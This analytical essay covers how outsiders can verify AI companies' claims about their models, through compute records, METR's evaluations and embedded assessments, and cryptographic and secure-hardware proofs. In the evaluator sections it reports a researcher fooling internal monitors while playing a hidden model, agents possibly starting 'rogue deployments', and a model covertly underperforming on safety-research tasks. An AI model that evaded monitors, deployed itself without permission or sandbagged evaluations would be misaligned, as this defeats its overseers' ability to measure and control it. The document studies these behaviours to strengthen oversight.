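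The evidence about Anthropic in 2025 is harder to reconcile. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. OpenAI may have had reasons to skew its estimate of a rival. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI also examined the data centres, and estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Adding other sites and chip types, it concludes that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

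Satellite images help outsiders estimate computing power because they show buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, often long before a site opens. They can't show who is renting the chips inside or what the chips are doing. A data centre used to train a secret model may look the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions.

These estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic spent all of that on renting chips at 2024 prices, it was renting the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s. The real number could be well above or below that, since prices have probably changed.

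Estimates like these can expose a large omission. If OpenAI's log for the end of 2025 had accounted for only 800,000 H100-equivalents, outsiders would have had good reason to ask about the rest. But the estimates are too imprecise to reveal a missing 6%. That share of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million is about 104,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate's 90% range is nine times as wide. The researchers also had to decide whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to sell a developer's models, which can change the estimate by 10% to 25%. An auditor would need contracts, invoices and records from the cloud companies to find a 6% omission.

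Suppliers' records could also help reveal computing power that is missing from developers' reports. Epoch AI tracks who buys, owns and uses AI chips. If sales figures were good enough, investigators could look for chips that a manufacturer had sold but appeared in nobody's accounts, including chips in a data centre they hadn't known about.

### A ceiling on the missing model

Compute records can't confirm that a company has declared every model, but they can limit how much training went into any model it left out. The most compute that an undeclared run could have used is

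share of compute unaccounted for × number of chips × useful operations per second × time.

For one million H100-class chips over 90 days, this gives the following limits. The last column shows how much compute a developer would have needed a year earlier to get the same result, if efficiency has improved sixfold since.

| Share unaccounted for | Largest possible undeclared run | Equivalent a year earlier |
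|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6% | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 20% | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

To rule out an undeclared run the size of the example model, the company would have to account for all but about 1.2% of its compute. That would be hard even if everyone agreed on what counts as research. The calculation also assumes that the chip count is right. If a data centre were missing from the list, an undeclared run could be larger than the calculation suggests.

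The limit applies only to the period that the records cover. A company could have trained a strong model before logging began, and storing it would take almost no compute. It could also make a declared model considerably more capable by training it a little more or giving it more computing time for each task. Neither would leave much compute unaccounted for, so someone would have to examine the models themselves.

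## What can outside evaluators confirm from inside a company?

AI companies have begun letting outsiders examine unreleased models, and some let them work in the company's offices for weeks or months. The terms of access strongly affect what these evaluators can confirm. METR has worked under several arrangements, some with the same company in the same year, so its record is useful for comparing them.

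### Four kinds of access

The most limited kind of outside evaluation is testing through an interface. The company gives the evaluator an account, and the evaluator sends the model tasks and scores the answers. Much of this testing takes place shortly before a release. In 2026 METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A high score supports the claim that the model behind the interface is at least that capable, but the evaluator can't learn from it what other models the company has.

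An evaluator can also review a company's own report, along with some of the private evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated AI research. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, and its staff survey questions. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative response. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A review like this can establish that an upper-bound claim is poorly supported, but it can't do much to confirm the claim, because the company picks the evidence.

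An evaluator assessing a whole company asks about all its models and how staff use them, whether or not a release is coming. The evaluator can then make claims about the best models the company has declared as of a given date.

Finally, evaluators can work inside the company. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, playing the part of an AI model trying to avoid detection. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming, as they might for a model that writes out its reasoning. Two people from METR and Redwood Research later did a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they found several new vulnerabilities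 in the system OpenAI uses to watch for misaligned behaviour. One such vulnerability is enough to disprove a claim that the system catches everything, and an outsider with only an interface could not have looked for it.

| Access | What an evaluator can confirm | What the company could still keep hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | A lower bound for one model | Every other model |
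| Reviewing a report with private evidence | Whether the evidence supplied supports the argument | Evidence it didn't supply |
| Assessing the whole company | Lower bounds for the best declared models, and tentative upper bounds | Models it didn't declare |
| Working inside | The pace of progress, flaws in internal systems and some omissions | Anything outside the agreed scope |

### A pilot with four companies

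Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. The claim about what they couldn't do is an upper bound on the agents' abilities, and METR expected it to go out of date quickly because it thought rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months.

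METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its private facts METR could make public. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved information for the report, so readers knew that four companies had finished but had no way to find out whether a fifth had started. This removes a useful signal, because a refusal can make outsiders more suspicious only if they hear about it.

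METR said it agreed to this because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader who commented on METR's summary thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary scheme, though stricter terms might have meant no pilot at all. METR wrote that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

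### How could METR know it had seen the best model?

To confirm that a model is a company's most capable, an evaluator has to know about all the company's other models. When METR was given access to companies' "most capable" models, it therefore relied on each company's claim that it had no models more capable than those.

Outside evaluators can strengthen a company's claim about its models by asking for it in writing. METR has asked companies for written assurances about the models under review and followed up with questions to employees. An assurance gives outsiders a definite statement to hold the company to, but they still have to trust the company that it is true.

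Interviews can help reveal a hidden model if enough employees know about it. Suppose an evaluator picks 15 employees at random. If 20% of staff know about the model, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15) that at least one of the 15 does. If 5% know, the chance is 54%, and if 1% know, it is 14%. If 5% know but only half of them would admit it, the chance of hearing about the model is 32%. All these figures could be much lower if the company chooses the interviewees.

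Records can help an evaluator check whether a company has left any models out of its disclosures. The evaluator could ask how many tokens staff had processed with each model over the past month. A model that most engineers relied on would be hard to leave out, because it would account for much of the total. A model used by only a dozen researchers might not stand out, so the evaluator would do better to look for the training run that produced it.

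Which model is "most capable" can also change during an assessment. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, so the right answer to METR's question may have changed partway through. An overall score can hide a model's lead in one skill, as it did with Anthropic's Model 2. Evaluators would be safer asking for the best model at each of several skills, and for a list of every model staff had used since the last visit.

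### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 went much deeper into a single company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves, and they neither asked for that access nor received it, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

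METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. Its main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
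| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa notes that it covers error in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly sped up, to 2.9, which would mean it makes almost three years of progress in one. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

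METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would also exaggerate the change.

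Access to internal scores did make a difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz compares METR's result with an earlier estimate of about 1.7. He argues that the scores of later internal models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who saw only public models could still believe this.

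The 1.9 figure measures how fast scores rise, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Taken literally, that means AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor overall.

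Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But a twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubling of overall progress could both be right, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument starts from the fact that capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

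speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With no extra computing power, working 2.5 times as fast therefore requires 2.5², or about six, times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, and she says substantially more or less is plausible.

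Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. So even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR couldn't confirm the kind of compute report that would help rule out an undeclared model.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR did this in a table that separates the important evidence it could discuss from the evidence it couldn't. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

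The benchmark result is therefore only the part of the evidence that METR could make public. Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished evidence is stronger. Readers can't confirm that, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. METR also disclosed that the team wasn't unanimous.

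Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive details that could help rivals. Companies will therefore tend to be most reluctant to share the most useful evidence about acceleration.

### The same estimate in public and in private

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

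The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

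The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could reasonably have assumed a figure like 1.3. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed it by November. In the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

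METR's figures don't establish whether the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the early-warning threshold. Two is well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been the fastest sustained period before AI began to help. METR called it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, and the evidence supports about as much as that. Without the private version, though, outsiders wouldn't have known that the company also considered it plausible.

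### Why a test can understate what a model can do

When evaluators do test models directly, several things can make them underestimate what a model can do. One is weak elicitation, since an outside tester may have a few weeks with a model and a limited budget, while the company's engineers have months and far more computing power. The tester's budget also limits how many times the model can try each task. If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 9.5%. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 will fail all 30 about a fifth of the time.

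Tests can also be too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For illustration, suppose a model with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability

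p = h / (h + t).

If the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours, a model with a horizon of 100 hours should complete 86% of them, and one with a horizon of 200 hours should complete 93%. On 20 such tasks, the first model would complete about 17 and the second 18 or 19. Chance could easily hide this difference, even though the second model can handle tasks twice as long. Testers need longer tasks to tell the models apart, but these are expensive to write and to time with human experts.

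A model may also perform below its ability without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks that looked like safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks that looked like capabilities research. Running more attempts won't necessarily correct for this, because the model may underperform every time.

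An evaluator with access to training has better ways to look for deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. Its team wants to find out whether training gives models a reason to subvert their own oversight, and whether signs of this would be visible in their reasoning. If the signs are visible, a low score will be somewhat more convincing when the model's reasoning contains none of them. If they aren't, evaluators will have to allow for deliberate underperformance in every upper bound they report.

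### Reasons to trust the evaluator

When the public can't see the evidence, it has to judge the evaluators who did, including how they are funded. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mainly for data analysis. METR also receives access and tokens from the other companies it has worked with, and uses them for its other research as well. Losing that support would hurt its work, so refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Donations help reduce this dependence, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

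People also move between evaluators and AI companies. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will happen often in a field with so few specialists, and a rule excluding everyone who might one day work for an AI company could leave hardly anyone to do the evaluations.

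The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out its criteria, which include expertise in testing frontier models and having no shares in the company. These are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. A company that disliked a critical report could choose a different evaluator next time without giving a reason. METR described a milder version of this risk, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

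Control over publication varies more than readers might expect, even between two METR reviews of the same Anthropic report.

| Work | What the evaluators could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | The best internal models and private information | It could redact its own information or leave silently |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | It could veto or redact the review |
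| Review of the section on automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | It could redact non-public information |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | It could redact non-public information |

Anthropic didn't use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But a veto can still distort the public record, because people can't read the reports a company blocks.

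Readers can compare such arrangements using Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' four assurance levels, which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand deception by the company. METR's work at Anthropic was unusually thorough, but it belongs in the lower half of the scale because it ended after eleven weeks, relied largely on records Anthropic had produced, and let Anthropic decline individual requests. Conclusions at those levels can be well founded if the company was honest with the evaluators, and METR gave no indication that Anthropic wasn't.

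In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that it may be too early to focus on verification, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could form their own views. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which is nearly impossible if both publish only a verdict.

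Her criticism applies less to claims about which models exist. "We have no model that scores above 180 on the AECI" is precise enough that an evaluator could verify it today without any theory of how AI might escape control. But her point about judging evaluators still applies, so an evaluator who confirmed the statement should also say how they searched for other models.

### Promises of permanent access

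In September 2026, Amodei promised to go further than one-off reviews by giving outside evaluators a permanent view of Anthropic's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he also called for slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

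Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. If that happened, evaluators could compare a company's claims with what its staff discuss every day, and many more people would have to conspire to hide a model from them.

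OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend).

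NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several researchers were disappointed because they thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that no one forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord but don't meet Altman's pledge.

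The programme could also miss hidden capabilities. OpenAI describes it as an evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and an assessor could study all three thoroughly without asking for a list of the company's models. A small addition to the agreements would help, such as a right to see which models staff can use and to ask about any the assessor hasn't tested. Apollo Research has at least secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If it asked for such a list and OpenAI refused, that right might allow it to say so.

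### Secrets and costs

Companies give good reasons for limiting access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Sharing secrets with more people also creates more ways for them to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

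One way to protect a company's sensitive information is to keep it on the company's premises. OpenAI's protocol calls for a secure on-site environment so that assessors needn't hold copies of its most sensitive data on their own systems. This protects against theft better than it keeps the company's methods from reaching competitors, because an evaluator who has read three companies' training plans can't forget them when visiting a fourth. The protocol therefore also covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

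Another reply is to give the full findings to a smaller audience. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted assessment of Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. Someone other than METR and Anthropic could then check METR's reasoning, though the public still couldn't.

The work itself seems to require modest amounts of staff time and money. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year of METR staff time, and Apollo Research's stay at OpenAI will take about two person-years. The $71 million that METR raised would cover roughly 16 hours of Anthropic's spending on computing, at the rate Josh You estimated for the third quarter of 2026. Companies also have to spend staff time, and METR thanked employees at all four companies in its pilot for their substantial effort. Some of that effort went into working out a new process, so later rounds should take less.

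Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. METR works as an evaluator for both Anthropic and OpenAI, ran the four-company pilot, and reviews several companies' reports. A mistake in its methods could therefore affect what the public believes about most of the industry. Training more evaluators would reduce that risk, but companies would also have to trust more people with the secrets they least want to share.

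## Can cryptography and secure hardware replace trust in an auditor?

If a company could prove facts about its models without revealing how they work, it would have to share fewer secrets with evaluators, and the public would need to trust the evaluators less. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools that can do part of this.

### Committing now and revealing later

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. If a company publishes a file's hash today and the file itself next year, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment. To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different files with the same hash. With SHA3-224, a standard function with a 224-bit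 output, that would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and describing them before they were fixed would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published SHA-3-224 hashes of some of the flaw reports and exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

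Until Anthropic reveals the exploits, the hashes prove very little because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the files "could be empty". Once Anthropic reveals an exploit, outsiders can run it and confirm that Anthropic had it when the hash was published. That supports a lower-bound claim about what the company and its model could do together, but readers still have to trust Anthropic's account of how little its staff helped.

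If a company commits to a test score between 0 and 100, an outsider can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches, so the company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A company could also commit to many different predictions and later reveal only the correct ones, which is easier to notice if every commitment is on a public list. Anthropic keeps such a list on its disclosure dashboard, where withdrawn entries stay visible. On 2 November 2026, the list held 7,349 commitments. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629.

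The list has two weaknesses. The countdown to revealing a flaw starts only when Anthropic reports it, so the entry for an unreported flaw could stay sealed indefinitely. The "date committed" comes from the company's records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of timing should save a copy of the list. For flaws that are still secret, human reviewers provide better evidence than the hashes do. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined.

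### A chip that signs a test score

A company can commit to a model's weights (its parameters) in the same way. The hash identifies one exact model, but someone still has to test that model. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When it starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

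*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to run AI evaluations in such an environment. Suppose a developer wants to show a government how well an unreleased model can hack but doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the evaluator wants to keep the test secret from the developer. They could proceed as follows.

1. The developer publishes h, the hash of the model's weights.
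2. The evaluator publishes t, the hash of the test. The test includes 100 tasks, the scoring program, the tools the model may use and a limit on computing time.
3. The secure environment starts and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, and both sides check it.
4. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only the secure environment can open them.
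5. The environment checks both files against h and t, runs the test and releases only the score. The model has solved 62 tasks.
6. The chip signs the statement "the model with hash h scored 62 on test t", which goes into a public log.

The order matters, because a developer who saw the test before committing could train the model on it.

| Statement | Does the signed score prove it? |
|---|---|
| Model h solved 62 of the 100 tasks in test t | Yes, if the chip and its software are secure |
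| Nobody swapped the model or the test after the commitments | Yes, on the same condition |
| The tasks are a good measure of hacking ability | No |
| The model couldn't score higher with better tools or more computing time | No, because the score covers only one method of elicitation |
| Staff use model h | No |
| Model h is the company's best | No |
| The company has no other models | No |

The signed score is therefore good evidence that a developer's best model is at least as capable as the score indicates, but poor evidence that it is no more capable. A developer could train a copy of its best model to fail hacking tasks and submit the copy, and every signature would still be genuine. Schnabl and colleagues also describe a server that attaches a signed statement to each answer, identifying the model that produced it. If a company's internal servers did this, outsiders could confirm that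 staff used model h, but not that they used no other models elsewhere.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU) outside a secure environment. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. To save memory, the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A signed score can therefore understate what a model can do, even if the developer is honest.

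Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in secure environments could reduce the overhead to about five times. But in 2025, when they wrote, a secure environment couldn't span several GPUs, so it couldn't hold a model too large for a single GPU.

Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone with its secret key could sign a false score, and researchers have found several ways to attack secure chips. Running the test on chips from different manufacturers would make a false score harder to pass off, but it would also give a thief more chances to steal the weights, since breaking any one chip would be enough. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation based on secure GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That would be a serious gap at Anthropic, which uses hundreds of thousands of Trainium chips.

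### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. It relies on the fact that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a company says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and see whether

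A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems extend random checks like this to the model's whole calculation. The company commits to its private numbers and disguises its replies, so the checker learns only whether the result is right.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to evaluations. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the score. The score can be the model's loss on text the auditor supplies, which an outsider would need to check a limit like Pachocki's. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations in the model, on passages of 512 tokens. The auditor doesn't see the weights but needs to know the model's architecture,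 which frontier developers often keep secret.

Proofs are becoming practical for larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a response came from a model the company has committed to. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers keep to limits on the pace of AI. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system tested on models with about 30 billion parameters, reports that FlashProve can handle a much larger model. FlashProve took 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token to generate a proof. At that speed, proofs for a model with 16 billion active parameters would take about 9 milliseconds per token.

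Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. No company could afford that for everything its models do, but it may be acceptable for a test. The simulated cyberattack AISI used needed at least 30 million tokens. At 9 milliseconds per token, the proof would take one GPU about 75 hours and cost roughly $150 at 2024 rental prices. The real cost would be higher, because FlashProve's 9-millisecond figure is for passages of about 1,000 tokens, and longer passages take more work per token. The proof also wouldn't cover the simulated computer network the model was attacking.

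| System | Largest model in the published tests | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price per token of a GPU | Requires trust in the chip maker |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Times cover only the main operations |
| Sable | 32 billion | Roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds a token | Doesn't hide the weights |
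| FlashProve | Much larger than Sable's | About 9 milliseconds a token for 16 billion active parameters | Proves a whole-number version of the model |

FlashProve's limitation matters because companies run their models with rounded decimals. Song points out that the outputs of the whole-number and rounded-decimal versions can diverge over long texts, so even an honest company might be unable to prove the answer its model gave. An evaluator could avoid this by testing the whole-number version, but would then have to check that it was as capable as the version staff use.

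Song's own system checks the model as the company runs it, but only at random points. If a company faked half of the work, each check would have a 50% chance of missing it, and the chance of all 105 checks missing it would be 2^−105. Song uses that many because a dishonest company could keep trying in private until it got a lucky set of checks. Even after 2^64 tries, its chance of success would be about 2^−41. But a company could fake slightly less than half of the work and always pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as many checks. Song has produced full proofs only for models much smaller than FlashProve's.

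Other researchers reduce the computation a proof needs by giving up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method took milliseconds, but each proof reveals a few of the model's weights and internal values.

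Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for frontier training. For now, though, rules based on training compute depend on what companies report.

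### Signed records of what the chips did

None of these proofs can reveal a model that the company never mentions. To detect one, outsiders need evidence about all the company's chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system with three parts.

Each chip would pause at random moments and store a hash of the model weights in its memory. The timing has to be random, or a developer could swap in harmless weights just before each recording. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights, and would have to show which run produced each hash. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips for unexplained hashes and signs of tampering, using a register that tracked every chip from the factory onwards.

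Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips to find a large hidden run. Suppose the run uses a fraction q of the company's chips for T days, and each chip records f hashes a day on average. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to examine about

s = ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))]

chips. The table applies this simplified version of Shavit's formula to a company with one million H100-class chips. It assumes one hash every ten days, a 30-day run and a 90% chance of detection.

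| Share of chips used for the hidden run | Chips to inspect | Largest possible run in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 40 | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 242 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 2,423 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

Dean and Larsen hoped to keep the error in compute-allocation reports to about 6%. If the logs worked, inspecting 40 chips a month would probably expose a single training run that used all of that 6%. The company could then put every model in its training records through a sealed test. The results would turn lower-bound claims into something close to an upper bound for the whole company, at least for the elicitation methods in the test.

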